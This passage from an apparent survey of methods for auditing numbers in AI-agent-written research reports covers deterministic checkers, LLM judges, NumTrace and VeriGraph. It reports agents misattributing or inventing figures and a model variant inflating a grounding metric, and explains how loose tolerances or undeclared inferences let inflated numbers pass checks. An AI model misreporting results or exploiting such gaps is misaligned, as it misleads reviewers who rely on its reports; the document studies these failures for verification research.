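Labelling by hand is slow, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues also built the automatic checker whose extraction and rounding rules appeared earlier. It uses no language model and always gives the same verdict on the same files. It differs from a presence check in how it decides whether a matching value is the right one.

**Extraction.** The checker reads the paper's LaTeX source, including numbers that the agent inserted through macros. It skips numbers with only one significant digit because they match too many unrelated values. It stores each remaining number with the surrounding 160 characters as context, or with the row label, column header and caption if the number is in a table.

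The evidence index lists every value in the machine-written result files, together with the words in the value's label and file path. At first, the index accidentally included rendered copies of the paper, so a number in the paper could serve as evidence for itself. The researchers noticed this while labelling the development sample and removed the copies.

The checker also marks some entries as bulk data, such as values in long arrays or in CSV files with more than 200 rows, and ignores them when it looks for a source. Reported summaries rarely come directly from raw data, and every traceable number in the labelled papers still had a source after this filtering. In chemistry, however, the filter could exclude real sources. A table of predicted solubilities for 5,000 molecules counts as bulk data, so if an agent correctly copied one value from it, the checker might not find the source.

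**Matching.** A reported value v with d decimal places matches a file value u if

|λu − v| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ

where λ is 1, or either 1 or 100 for percentages.

**Context score.** For each match, the checker measures how many words the two contexts share:

s = |C ∩ E| / √(|C ∪ E| × |C|)

Here C is the set of content words around the reported number, and E is the set of those in the entry's label and file path. The numerator counts the words C and E share, and the denominator grows as either context gets longer. The number's overall score, S, is the score of its best match.

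Suppose eight content words surround a reported log S, the correct entry has three, and two words appear in both contexts. Together the contexts contain nine different words, so the score is 2/√(9 × 8), or 0.24. If the agent packs several results into one sentence, so that 18 content words surround the number, the same two shared words give 2/√(19 × 18), or 0.11. The strict version of the checker requires at least 0.12, so it would not certify the second number, but it would certify the first if that number also passed the next test.

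**Decoys.** In files full of similar results, a wrong number can land next to a plausible label by chance. The checker therefore makes up to ten decoys by changing the reported number by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units in its last decimal place, in both directions. It scores each decoy in the same way, with the same surrounding text, and computes

p = (1 + number of decoys that score at least S) / (1 + number of decoys)

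With ten decoys, p is 1/11, or 0.09, if the reported number beats all of them. A single tie raises p to 2/11, or 0.18. The strict version requires p to be at most 0.1, so one tie blocks certification.

A number is certified if it meets both requirements, untraced if no entry outside the bulk data matches it, and unattributed otherwise. The researchers fixed both thresholds before anyone labelled a number, so they could not have tuned the thresholds to the labels.

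### Two published examples

The scores explain the checker's verdicts on the two numbers used earlier to distinguish presence from provenance. The reported entropy of 0.8749 bits differs from the file's 0.87487 by 0.00003, within the rounding allowance of 0.00005. The sentence mentions "half-chain entropy" and "bits", and the file's key is `half_chain_entropy_bits`, so the contexts overlap well and the score is 0.38. None of the decoys, which run from 0.8739 to 0.8759, scores as high. The checker certifies the number because its score is above 0.12 and p is 0.09.

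For the encoder result of 0.1000, the best of the 24 matches is the training setting. Its context scores only 0.11, so the checker leaves the number unattributed. One more shared word would probably have pushed the score over the threshold, and the attribution would then have depended on the decoy test.

### What each part of the checker adds

Alfaqeeh and colleagues added the checker's parts one at a time and tested each version on all 211 labelled numbers that were real claims. The last column shows how often each version accepted the 1,351 deliberately wrong values, none of which the checker uses in its own decoy test.

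| Rule | Accepted | Traceable | Precision (95% interval) | Weighted recall | Wrong values accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| value appears anywhere | 208 | 158 | 76% (70–82%) | 100% | 87.4% |
| and is not bulk data | 206 | 158 | 77% (70–82%) | 100% | 71.7% |
| and has a context score of at least 0.12 | 103 | 95 | 92% (85–97%) | 54% | 18.9% |
| and beats its decoys (strict checker) | 85 | 78 | 92% (84–97%) | 35% | 1.3% |

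The presence check in the first row is almost useless here. It accepts 50 of the 53 unsupported numbers. After weighting, it accepts 87% of them in the held-out sample and 95% in the part of the development sample set aside for testing. Its precision is 76%, hardly better than the 75% that would come from accepting every number.

The context score is the main safeguard against misattribution. It reduces the unsupported numbers accepted from 48 to eight, but also rejects 63 traceable ones.

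The decoy test removes only one more unsupported number, along with 17 more traceable ones, but it reduces the share of wrong values accepted from 18.9% to 1.3% (last column). These wrong values lie close to real results, as the test's decoys do, so the rate may differ for numbers that an agent invents in some other way. Someone who worries only about misattribution could skip the decoy test and certify more numbers.

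The strict checker performed similarly on the held-out sample. The annotators could trace 27 of the 29 numbers it certified. After weighting, its precision was 95% (interval 85–100%) and its recall was 34% (24–47%). A looser version, with no minimum context score and a more forgiving decoy test, raised recall to 55% (41–71%). Its precision was 89% (74–98%), but it accepted 8.7% of the deliberately wrong values.

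### Why correct numbers go uncertified

With a recall of about a third, the checker leaves most correct numbers uncertified. The researchers examined 37 traceable numbers that it had missed:

- In 13 cases it found the right entry, but the context score was just too low, typically because the sentence reported several numbers.
- In six cases the decoys scored as well as the real number. This happens in dense grids of similar results, where neighbouring values have similar labels.
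- In 18 cases the wrong entry outranked the right one. It was usually a line from a log or a value with a vague label.

These problems are unrelated to whether the number is right. Of the numbers that the checker had not certified, the annotators could trace 19 of 31 in the held-out sample and 61 of 95 in the development sample.

In a paper with 100 reported results, the checker would certify about 23 at the rates given earlier. Between 44 and 55 of the remaining 77 would have a proper source, and the other 22 to 33 would not. A reviewer who rejected all 77 would therefore reject more supported numbers than unsupported ones.

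The checker also misses some of the most common errors because it skips whole numbers. A paper could have every decimal certified and still report 400 epochs when the logs show 320, or ten seeds when the agent ran nine.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that agents should save results under descriptive labels and insert them into the paper directly from the files instead of retyping them. They expect this to prevent most misattribution, but they haven't tested it.

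### Embeddings and a language model as alternatives

Counting shared words is a crude way to compare contexts, so the researchers tried two alternatives. One replaces the word count with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, with similar lists for similar meanings. The other asks Claude Opus 5.5 for a label, giving it the same labelling guide, text and three candidate entries that the annotators saw. The researchers compared the methods on 129 labelled numbers not used for tuning, 94 of them traceable.

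| Method | Accepted | Traceable | Precision (95% interval) | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| embeddings, no decoy test | 21 | 20 | 95% (76–100%) | 21% |
| embeddings with the decoy test | 54 | 40 | 74% (60–85%) | 43% |
| strict checker | 57 | 51 | 89% (78–96%) | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 102 | 91 | 89% (82–94%) | 97% |
| checker and Claude both accept | 52 | 51 | 98% (90–100%) | 54% |

Embeddings did worse than word overlap. Labels in result files are often abbreviations such as `rel_l2_std`, where the last three letters distinguish a standard deviation from a mean. A general-purpose embedding, built to recognise paraphrases, can easily miss that difference.

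Claude recognised 97% of the traceable numbers here and 95% of those in the full set of 211. But in the full set, it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers, while the checker accepted seven. All 19 were misattributed values, the most important kind of error for this check to catch.

Claude accepts more wrong numbers than the checker largely because it accepts more numbers overall. In the table's sample of 129, 89% of the numbers each method accepts are traceable. Claude's precision would be lower on a whole paper, because the sample has a larger share of the easy numbers that the checker certifies. The checker certifies 23% of a paper's numbers on average, and at that rate the same data imply a precision of about 85% for Claude.

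The two methods work best together. Of the 52 numbers that both accepted, 51 were traceable, compared with 40 of the 50 that only Claude accepted. A reviewer could therefore rely on the numbers that both accept and use Claude's other answers to decide what to check first. Claude also depends on the checker, whose search chooses the three entries Claude sees.

### Comparing agents by their certified numbers

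Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran the strict checker on the whole benchmark and got usable results for 99 of the 135 submissions. Most of the others had files that were too large to store or took too long to process, and three contained no checkable numbers. The 99 papers contain 14,577 numbers, an average of about 147 each.

On average, the checker certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but 8% to 17% in the other seven agents' papers. The Astra figure comes from just four papers with 113 numbers in total.

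Because the checker's recall doesn't seem to depend on the agent, the researchers conclude that the two OpenAI agents report more traceable numbers. In the labelled sample, the checker certified 50% of Sol's traceable numbers and 49% of the other agents'. But this similarity is partly due to the sampling. The researchers aimed to draw about 40% of the labelled numbers from those the checker had certified, whatever share of the paper's numbers it had certified, which pushes the agents' recall figures closer together.

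Recall seems to vary, because a checker that finds only half of the traceable numbers can't certify 63% or 76% of a paper's numbers unless many of the certified numbers are settings instead of results. We can't tell from the certified share whether the OpenAI agents report their numbers more accurately or use clearer labels or simpler sentences.

Claude Opus 5.5's results are also hard to explain. The LLM judge failed it on only 14% of the criteria about tracing numbers, close to Sol's 8%, yet the checker certified only 14% of its numbers. The judge applies about 2.4 such criteria to each paper, so it examines only a few headline results out of well over a hundred numbers. Opus 5.5 may get those right and be careless with the rest. It may also write dense sentences that the checker handles badly. The researchers examined 14 of its uncertified numbers and found that some were traceable, while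 others had been calculated by the agent during writing and never saved. They leave the explanation open.

### A different judge passes twice as many papers

The benchmark's headline figure of 21 passes depends on one judge, GPT-6 Astra, which is also the model behind the best-scoring agent. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions with the same instructions and criteria. Claude passed 12 of them, while Astra had passed six. They disagreed on eight submissions, seven of which Claude passed and Astra failed.

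With only eight disagreements, a split at least as uneven as seven to one would occur about 7% of the time even if both judges were equally lenient. The evidence for a difference is stronger on individual criteria, where the share Claude marked as failed was 5.4 percentage points lower per submission on average (p = 0.014).

Some of the difference may be noise, because Claude graded 26 of the 30 submissions only once. The researchers argue that Claude's verdicts are consistent, but they could test this on only four submissions. Lee and colleagues had both judges grade 52 submissions four times each. Astra gave the same integrity verdict all four times on 86.5% of them, and Claude did so on only 69.2%, so a single verdict from Claude could easily have been different. The original procedure is also stricter by design, because it combines four gradings and counts a tie on any criterion as a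 failure.

Both judges ranked the OpenAI agents first, the Anthropic agents next and the open-weight agents last. Relative to Astra, Claude was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents. Its failure rate was 8.6 points lower than Astra's for those agents and 2.2 points lower for OpenAI's. This would fit a judge favouring its own company's models, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The judges also ran in different software with different access to files, so even a clear difference would have had several possible causes. Human experts have not yet ruled on the 438 criteria on which the judges disagreed, so it isn't known which judge is more accurate.

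## Audits of converted and calculated numbers

A checker that looks for a reported number among the tool outputs can find only numbers the agent copied. Agents also convert, combine and summarise what their tools return, sometimes while writing, without saving the result, so a correct number may match nothing in the trace. To check such a number, someone has to find the calculation that produced it.

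### Ten kinds of derived value

The table gives an invented example of each common kind. The last column shows a wrong statement that would pass a digit check, usually because the agent copied a real output into the wrong place.

| Kind | Tool outputs | Correct report | Wrong report that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| rounding | log S of A: −3.214 | −3.21 | "log S of B: −3.21" |
| unit change | barrier: 18.4 kcal/mol | 77.0 kJ/mol | 18.4 kJ/mol |
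| scale change | solubility: 0.000611 mol/L | 0.611 mmol/L | 0.000611 mmol/L |
| percent or percentage points | hit rates: 0.40, then 0.50 | up by 25%, or by 10 percentage points | up by 50% |
| difference | barriers: 18.4 in gas, 21.0 in water | water adds 2.6 kcal/mol | water adds 21.0 kcal/mol |
| ratio | yields: 62% and 31% | twice the yield | 62% more product |
| mean over runs | barriers: 18.1, 18.4 and 19.3 | mean 18.6 | mean 18.4 |
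| count | 5,000 predictions, 37 of them above −2 | 37 very soluble molecules | 5,000 very soluble molecules |
| ranking | log S: −3.214 (A), −4.108 (B) | A is more soluble | B is more soluble |
| log transform | log S: −3.214 | 6.11 × 10⁻⁴ mol/L | ln S: −3.214 |

Exact matching rejects every correct number in the third column. Allowing for rounding corrects this only in the first row. On most of the other rows, a digit check rejects the converted number and accepts the unconverted one with a new unit or label. An agent that forgets to convert kilocalories to kilojoules would therefore score better than one that converts them correctly.

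A checker can try common conversion factors, as the checker for agent-written papers does when it multiplies by 100 to match percentages. If a tool output is 18.4 kcal/mol, trying a factor of 4.184 would let the checker accept 77.0 kJ/mol. It would still wrongly accept 18.4 kJ/mol unless it also checked the unit, and each extra factor makes a wrong number more likely to match some output by chance.

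The mean row resembles an error that annotators found in real papers, where an agent reported one seed's result as the average over three. Counts are hard to check because small whole numbers occur everywhere in a log, so a checker either accepts nearly all of them or skips them. A digit check lets rankings through because they contain no numbers to look up.

An entailment checker reads words as well as digits, but it has to do the arithmetic itself, so its results on unit changes and log transforms depend on whether the model can do the conversion. A checker that responds to overall similarity will probably accept "The barrier is 18.4 kJ/mol" when the tool output gives 18.4 in a different unit, and it may accept "up by 10%" for a rise of 10 percentage points. Means, counts and rankings depend on several records, so a checker that reads one record at a time will tend to reject correct ones.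 These are predictions from how the checkers work, not measured error rates.

### One ratio with two answers

The invented solubility report said that molecule A is "about eight times as soluble" as molecule B. The two log values do give a ratio of 10^0.894, or 7.83, so the claim looks right. But log S counts moles per litre, and a chemist who is preparing a dose may care about grams per litre. Suppose A has a molar mass of 250 grams per mole and B has 500:

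- A: 6.11 × 10⁻⁴ mol/L × 250 g/mol = 0.153 g/L
- B: 7.80 × 10⁻⁵ mol/L × 500 g/mol = 0.039 g/L

By mass, A is only 3.9 times as soluble. The phrase "eight times as soluble" doesn't include a unit, so the trace supports one reading of it and contradicts the other. A checker can't settle this by calculating more carefully, so the report has to specify which ratio it uses.

Rounding causes a smaller problem. If the checker recalculates from the rounded values printed in the report, −3.21 and −4.11, it gets a ratio of 7.94. It would then reject a correct claim of "7.83 times" that an agent calculated from the full values. An error of 0.01 in a logarithm changes the ratio by about 2.3%, so the true ratio could be anywhere between 7.76 and 8.13. The checker should therefore recalculate from the stored outputs.

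### Searching for a formula that fits

When no single output matches a reported number, a checker can search for a combination of outputs that does. This approach is older than research agents. *Verifying Text Summaries of Relational Data Sets* (Jo, Trummer and colleagues, 2018) presents AggChecker, which tests newspaper articles and other summaries against the data they describe.

AggChecker translates a sentence into possible database queries, runs them and compares the results with the number in the text. Each query combines one of eight functions (count, count of distinct values, sum, average, minimum, maximum, percentage and conditional probability) with conditions on the data. The system uses keywords near the number to judge which columns and conditions are relevant, giving less weight to words further away. It also learns which kinds of query are common in the article, since claims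 in one text tend to be about the same things. It typically runs tens of thousands of candidate queries per article.

One of the test articles is about suspensions in American football. It mentions four lifetime bans, of which "one was for gambling". These are some of the candidates for "one":

| Candidate query | Result | Probability before seeing results (theme, keywords) | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
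| number of indefinite suspensions for gambling | 1 | 0.057, 0.008 | 0.197 |
| number of all suspensions for gambling | 5 | 0.137, 0.012 | 0.059 |
| gambling as a percentage of suspensions | 1.86 | 0.011, 0.012 | 0.006 |
| total games lost to substance-abuse suspensions | 78,398 | 0.011, 0.006 | 0.002 |

The second query scored higher on both theme and keywords, but the first ranked ahead because it returned the number in the text. Jo and colleagues reason that correct claims are more common than incorrect ones, so a match is a "strong (but not decisive!)" sign that the system has found the right query.

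The same reasoning can hide an error. If the journalist had miscounted and written that five lifetime bans were for gambling, matching would have favoured the count of all gambling suspensions, and the false sentence could have passed. The assumption is also less safe for research agents, because about a quarter of the reported results in the human-labelled sample of agent-written papers had no proper source.

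AggChecker shows users its most likely reading of each claim and lets them correct it. On 53 articles with 392 claims, it revealed errors in roughly a third of the articles. Users checked text about six times faster with it than with an ordinary database interface.

Its queries would still miss simple scientific claims. Their conditions can only test whether a column equals a given value, so they can't count molecules with a log S above −2. They also can't compute logarithms.

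Research on table verification deals with the same problem. *TabFact* (2020) pairs about 118,000 statements with 16,000 Wikipedia tables, and a system has to decide whether the table supports or refutes each statement. One of its two baseline methods turns the statement into small programs and runs them on the table. *SciTab* (2023) uses about 1,200 claims from scientific papers, and checking them takes several steps of reasoning over a table. Of the models tested, only GPT-4 did much better than guessing. Both benchmarks require only a label, so a system can give the correct one after doing the wrong calculation.

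### How many formulas fit by chance

With enough outputs, a search will find a formula for almost any number. For example, if a trace has 200 numerical outputs and a report claims a value of 4.37, a search will probably find a formula that produces 4.37 from some of those outputs.

1. There are 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 pairs of outputs.
2. Each pair gives one sum, one product, two differences (a − b and b − a) and two ratios (a/b and b/a). That makes 6 × 19,900 = 119,400 candidates.
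3. A candidate rounds to 4.37 if it lies between 4.365 and 4.375. On a base-ten logarithmic scale, this range has a width of log₁₀(4.375/4.365) = 0.000994.
4. Assume that the candidates spread evenly on that scale over six powers of ten, say from 0.001 to 1,000. The share that falls in the range is 0.000994/6, or about 0.000166.
5. The expected number of chance matches is 119,400 × 0.000166, or about 20.

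The even spread in step 4 is an assumption. The count also ignores minus signs, so whenever a difference matches, its reverse does too, and the same coincidence is counted twice. Removing the duplicates leaves 99,500 candidates and about 16 matches. With or without them, the search is almost certain to find a formula even if the agent invented the number.

More digits help. With the same 119,400 candidates:

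| Reported value | Expected chance matches |
|---|---|
| 4 | 2,200 |
| 4.4 | 196 |
| 4.37 | 20 |
| 4.370 | 2 |
| 4.3700 | 0.2 |

Few reports give five significant digits, and they shouldn't for predictions with errors of half a log unit. Searching fewer outputs also helps. With 45 outputs, the expected number of chance matches for 4.37 falls to about one. Trying more formulas increases the number. If the checker also tries the mean of any three of the 200 outputs, it adds 1,313,400 candidates and about 218 chance matches.

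Real outputs often lie close together, which can make coincidences more common than the even spread suggests. The invented solubility trace has only five outputs, and the even spread predicts about half a match for "eight". If the search ignores signs, there are actually four:

- the log S of A divided by its standard deviation: −3.214/0.41 = −7.84
- the log S of A divided by B's standard deviation: −3.214/0.38 = −8.46
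- the docking energy plus A's standard deviation: −8.43 + 0.41 = −8.02
- the docking energy plus B's standard deviation: −8.43 + 0.38 = −8.05

None of them measures how much better A dissolves, although the first is within 0.01 of the true ratio of 7.83. The correct formula, ten to the power of a difference, isn't among the four operations, so the search would accept a correct claim based on a meaningless calculation.

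A checker can reduce chance matches by combining only outputs whose labels fit the sentence, such as the log S values of A and B. It can also run the same search on nearby decoy numbers. If the search finds formulas for 4.35 and 4.39 too, the formula for 4.37 is weak evidence that the number was calculated from those outputs.

### Declared derivations

The search is unnecessary if the agent states how it got the number. For the solubility ratio, a declaration might look like this:

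```
claim:   A is 7.83 times as soluble as B, by moles
x:       log S of A, solubility predictor, run 1
y:       log S of B, solubility predictor, run 1
formula: 10^(x - y)
```

The checker looks up x and y in the trace, recalculates the formula and compares the result with the claim, allowing for rounding. "Eighty times", which would pass in NabaOS, now fails. The checker compares the claim with one candidate instead of 119,400, so a wrong number has little chance of passing by coincidence. If the agent has to declare its formula before it sees the checker's verdict, it also can't easily try different formulas until one passes.

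In the *Vibe-Trading* system, the agent submits its answer with a hidden set of declarations, each of which points to a tool call, a field or a run. The system removes the declarations before it releases the answer. If a check fails, the system can repair the reference, fetch more evidence or ask for a new draft. As a last resort, it deletes the unsupported figures or releases a fallback message instead of the answer.

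Its builders tested part of this on 24 fixed claims about two synthetic trading simulations. Eight claims were correct, eight gave one run's value as the other's, and eight were invented. The full check classified all 24 correctly. A version that pooled the values of both runs accepted all eight swapped values, and a version that couldn't use the simulation's output files rejected all eight correct claims. However, the claims were ordinary performance measures taken straight from the runs, so the experiment tests whether the system can match each value to the run it came from, not how well it replays calculations.

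In four complete trials with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the agent saved the correct results every time, but the system released the full answer in only one. In two trials it deleted figures it classified as unsupported, and in the fourth it did not confirm results that the agent had calculated and saved correctly.

### Building the record during the calculation

An agent can also record its derivations as it works. Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriGraph*, trained a model with eight billion parameters to do this for data analysis. The agent writes and runs Python code while the system builds a graph that links the raw data to the final claims. The graph grows in three ways:

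- **Calculation.** After each piece of code runs, the system notes which variables are new and which earlier variables the code used to compute them. The agent doesn't have to declare anything.
- **Binding.** The agent writes a sentence with a gap, such as "A is {x} times as soluble as B", and names the variable that fills it. The system inserts the value.
- **Inference.** The agent states a conclusion in words, lists the earlier claims it relies on and gives its reasoning.

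Binding prevents copying errors because the model doesn't type the number. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend something similar for papers. A reader who doubts a number can rerun the code that produced it.

The system rejects a sentence with no gap, but it doesn't check the words around the gap. "A is {x} times as toxic as B" would pass with the same variable. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the check "enforces provenance, not semantic truth". The system checks inferences even less strictly. When the model runs, it confirms that the listed premises are earlier claims, that neither the conclusion nor the reasoning is empty, and that the reasoning isn't too long. An agent could therefore state "A is eighty times as soluble as B" as an inference from the two log values, and the system wouldn't recalculate the number. A stricter system would require every derived number to come from code.

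To measure the effect, the researchers split each answer into claims and calculated the share that could be recovered from the evidence each method exposes. VeriGraph reached 87.6%, compared with 78.5% for the best of the other agents, GPT-5.4 with an ordinary Python tool. Part of this advantage comes from the format, since VeriGraph produces an organised graph and an ordinary agent leaves only a transcript.

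The measure can also be high when the answers are poor. One version of the model, trained without the stage that used complete worked examples, learned to attach evidence to its claims but not to solve the problem. It had the highest grounding of all, at 95.0%, but its score on a set of table questions fell from 73.6 to 6.2.

Developers who reward an agent only for correct answers may train it to keep worse records. In the training results, the model's grounding was 85.3% before reinforcement learning. When the researchers rewarded only the final answer, grounding fell to 76.5% and the overall benchmark score dropped. When they also rewarded working code and valid inferences, grounding rose to 87.6%.

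### What a replay misses

A replay establishes that a formula, applied to certain outputs, gives the reported number. The solubility example can still go wrong in several ways.

The agent may choose the wrong operation. If it divides one log S value by the other, it gets 4.108/3.214 = 1.28 and reports that A is "1.3 times as soluble". Both inputs are real and the arithmetic is correct, but the result is meaningless. To catch this, a checker would need a rule for each quantity, such as "to compare two log S values, subtract them and raise ten to the result".

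The agent may choose the wrong inputs. For example, it could average the best three of five runs and list only those three as its inputs. Recalculating the mean from the listed inputs would give the same number, so only a rule requiring the mean to include all five runs would reveal the omission.

The data may be labelled with the wrong unit. Suppose the predictor returned the logarithm of grams per litre, but its output is labelled as moles per litre. The replay still gives 7.83, but with the molar masses above, the true ratio in moles per litre is 15.7.

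Finally, the agent may describe a correct result wrongly. In the *Vibe-Trading* trials, two reports concerned options, which are contracts to buy or sell a share at a fixed price. Both reports labeled theta, the rate at which an option's value changes over time, as annual, although the tool had returned it per day. For the option to buy in that test, the standard pricing formula gives about −6.41 per year, or −0.018 per calendar day, so a reader would underestimate the loss by a factor of 365. The saved numbers were correct, and the researchers found the error only by comparing the reports' wording with the tool's conventions.

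### The NumTrace test

Zhu and colleagues ran the most direct test of these errors, although in finance. Their benchmark, NumTrace, contains 540 questions about 2,163 documents filed with the US financial regulator. The questions cover company accounts (120), executives' deferred pay (200) and shareholdings (220). The reference answers include 1,391 values reported in the filings and 661 that must be derived with a formula.

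The researchers tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Each model searched the filings, quoted the lines it needed, chose a scale and a formula for each answer, and wrote a short report. A program evaluated the formulas, so the models couldn't make plain arithmetic mistakes. The results therefore provide little evidence about agents that calculate while they write.

Every claim gets the separate verdicts on value, binding and support described earlier. For a calculated claim, the first two work like this:

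1. **Value.** The digits of each input must match the cited source, and the agent's formula, applied to the agent's own inputs, must give the reported number.
2. **Binding.** Each input must refer to the right quantity, period and scope, and have the right scale. If the inputs are copied correctly and the arithmetic is right but the result differs from the reference answer, the claim fails here.

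One claim about ExxonMobil passes all three checks. Claude added $4,955 million of debt due within a year to $36,755 million of long-term debt and correctly reported a total of $41.71 billion.

A claim about the bank Jefferies passes only the value check. The question was how the bank's largest shareholdings had changed in value over a quarter. DeepSeek subtracted $1.73 million from $245.26 million and reported a rise of $243.54 million. Both inputs are in the filings and the subtraction is correct, so the number would pass a replay. But the inputs describe shares in Alphabet. The largest holding, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, had risen in value by $70.7 million.

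| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims scored | 1,454 | 1,347 | 1,568 |
| Pass value | 99.0% | 98.8% | 95.2% |
| Pass binding | 93.8% | 94.7% | 84.6% |
| Pass support | 92.4% | 93.2% | 78.1% |
| Fail at least one check | 110 | 92 | 345 |
| Pass value but fail binding | 90 | 71 | 233 |
| of these, calculated results that miss the reference answer | 39 | 37 | 103 |

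Claims that pass on value but fail on binding make up 81.8% of Claude's failing claims, 77.2% of GPT-6 Astra's and 67.5% of DeepSeek's. They make up 6.2%, 5.3% and 14.9% of all scored claims, respectively.

The last row partly separates copied numbers from calculated ones. Of the 394 claims with this error, 179 (45%) are calculated results that don't match the reference answer. Zhu and colleagues note that such a claim is a wrong answer and not always a mislabelled number. Without these claims, the shares of failing claims drop to 72%, 62% and 54%. The other 215 claims may also include calculated numbers, such as a result that used an input from the wrong year. Calculated numbers therefore account for at least 45% of these errors.

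The benchmark's design also makes errors more likely to show up as binding failures. The value check ignores scale and doesn't compare signs with the reference answer, and a program does the arithmetic, so few claims can fail on value. Of 350 claims about a change, 20 had the wrong direction but passed the value check, and all 20 failed the binding check.

### Where the agents went wrong

Questions about the total holdings of groups of related investment firms were the hardest. They make up 11% of the benchmark but produced 172 of the 394 errors (44%). In half of those errors, the agent gave one firm's holding as the group's total, much as a research agent might report one run's result as the mean. The evidence comes from only nine groups, so the exact rates are uncertain.

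One set of 40 questions tests a change of unit by asking about the quarters on either side of it. Investment firms reported the value of their holdings in thousands of dollars until January 2023 and in dollars after that, with no unit given next to the number. Claude passed the binding check on 92.7% of its claims, GPT-6 Astra on 97.8% and DeepSeek on 79.3%. Claude and GPT-6 Astra mostly handled this conversion correctly, at least when the rule depended only on the filing date.

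Poor search results may have caused some errors. In a separate trial with template queries, the search tool found all the necessary text for only 57% of the questions, and for 10% of those about a firm's three largest holdings. An agent that never saw the largest holding can't report it, but could say that it didn't find the holding.

### How far to trust the scores

A financial analyst reviewed 360 of the scored claims. Of the 152 failing claims in that sample, 131 (86%) had the right value but the wrong binding, which supports the main finding. The analyst saw labels from two language models before deciding, which may have influenced some judgements.

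The automatic value verdict was unreliable on the few claims it rejected, as the analyst considered 26 of 31 such claims correct. If that is typical, real copying errors are even rarer than the table suggests. The binding verdict was better overall but passed too many claims about group totals. The analyst rejected 11 of the 14 it had passed.

The scorer needed many corrections before it was usable. In the first sample of Claude's failures, 172 of 224 were the scorer's mistakes, such as misreading a date or counting a refusal as a missing answer. Fixing them raised Claude's binding pass rate from 70.8% to 93.8% without changing Claude's reports. Early error rates from a similar checker for science will probably reflect the checker's mistakes more than the agent's.

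On a benchmark, a simpler test, comparing the agent's number with the reference answer, rejects 337 of the 374 misattributed claims that have a numerical reference. The other 37 give the right number from the wrong place. In one, the agent had to find Apple's limit on deferred pay for the 2022 financial year and took it from the 2024 document, which gives the same 50%. The simpler test can't be used outside a benchmark, where there are no reference answers. NumTrace's binding check can't be used there either, because it relies on a database of what each printed number refers to.

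### What a scientific equivalent would need

Zhu and colleagues compare their work with 12 other evaluations. The two from outside finance judge whether a source supports a claim but don't check which entity, period or unit a number refers to. *SciTab* uses scientific tables, but its claims come from published papers, not agents' reports.

Much of the NumTrace design would transfer to chemistry. It records five things about each number, and each has a rough counterpart in a tool output:

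| NumTrace field | Example in finance | Counterpart in chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| entity | Jefferies | molecule B |
| concept | debt due within a year | predicted log S, as opposed to measured |
| period | fourth quarter of 2025 | run 3, with water as the solvent |
| unit | thousands of dollars | kcal/mol |
| scope | one firm or the whole group | one run or the mean of five |

The labels would be harder to obtain for quantum-chemistry logs than for company accounts. US companies tag many of the numbers in their accounts with a machine-readable concept, date and unit. Even starting from these tags, the researchers needed 216 rules to produce the reference answers, and 194 of those rules were their own choices where others were possible. A quantum-chemistry log often prints an energy with only a short label, and the method and solvent may be hundreds of lines away or in a separate input file.

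The software that runs the tool could attach these labels when it saves the output, since it already has the arguments of the call. A checker could then compare the fields of a claim with those of each input, and reject a calculation that subtracts a gas-phase energy from a solvated one unless the claim is about the effect of the solvent. Nobody has measured how much this would help. The agents in NumTrace read plain text without the tags, and Zhu and colleagues didn't test whether showing the agents the tags would have prevented any errors.

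## Audits that builders of research agents ran on their own reports

Some research agents check their claims while they write, and their builders report how many pass. The pass rates can be very high, but the builders decide which claims to count, how close a match has to be, and who labels them.

### How ScientistOne ties a number to a log line

Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, describe a Google system that reads the literature on a computing problem, searches for a solution and writes a paper about it. The writing goes through five steps:

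1. A language model reads the experiment log, scores, code and literature notes, then writes an outline. Every factual claim in the outline has a tag that names its source, such as a line in the log.
2. A program confirms that each source exists and that the headline score matches the best run.
3. The model looks for contradictions, exaggeration and unfair comparisons, then rewrites the outline and drops or softens unsupported claims. Steps 2 and 3 can run twice, and the system gives up if too few claims have support.
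4. The model writes the paper one section at a time and tags each number with its source.
5. A program compares each number with its tagged source. The model rewrites or removes the sentences that fail, then deletes all the tags.

Because of the last step, someone who has only the finished paper can't see which log line a number came from.

Meng and colleagues applied the log-line check to 15 papers, three on each of five tasks. The program extracted 639 numerical claims, and 627 (98.1%) agreed with the log. Most of the 12 failures were false alarms. For example, the program treated the "80" in "80GB GPU" as an experimental result and read the subscript in S_{k−1} as the number −1. The researchers checked the 12 by hand, found at most two to four real mismatches, and estimated the corrected agreement rate at about 99%.

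This correction can only raise the rate, because it removes false alarms from the failures but not wrong numbers from the 627 passes. Claims without a source can't lower the rate either, because the program drops any claim that the writer tagged as "unsourced" or tagged incorrectly. Dropping them is sensible when writing a paper, but the 98.1% then covers only the numbers for which the model named a source.

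### What a 5% tolerance accepts

The program passes a reported value v against a logged value u if

|v − u| ≤ 0.05 × |u|

If the logged value is 0.850, the tolerance accepts any reported value from 0.8075 to 0.8925, including 0.812. This is 85 times wider than the range that rounding to three decimals requires, 0.8495 to 0.8505.

The effect depends on how much a few per cent matters for the quantity. The table applies the rule to two of ScientistOne's benchmark results and to the predicted solubility of molecule A:

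| Logged value | Accepted range | What the range includes |
|---|---|---|
| database task, score 0.7222 (higher is better) | 0.686 to 0.758 | the human expert's 0.6920 and the top agent's 0.7520 |
| network task, cost 618.08 (lower is better) | 587.2 to 649.0 | the human expert's 626.24 |
| log S −3.214 | −3.375 to −3.053 | solubilities from 31% too low to 45% too high |

On the database task, ScientistOne came fifth of the eight entries that Meng and colleagues compare. Reporting its score as 0.755 instead of 0.7222 would move it to first place and still pass the 5% check. Step 2 gives the headline score some extra protection by comparing the score in the outline with the best run. Secondary results, such as the effect of removing one component, depend much more on the 5% check.

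### Why naming the line helps, and what it leaves open

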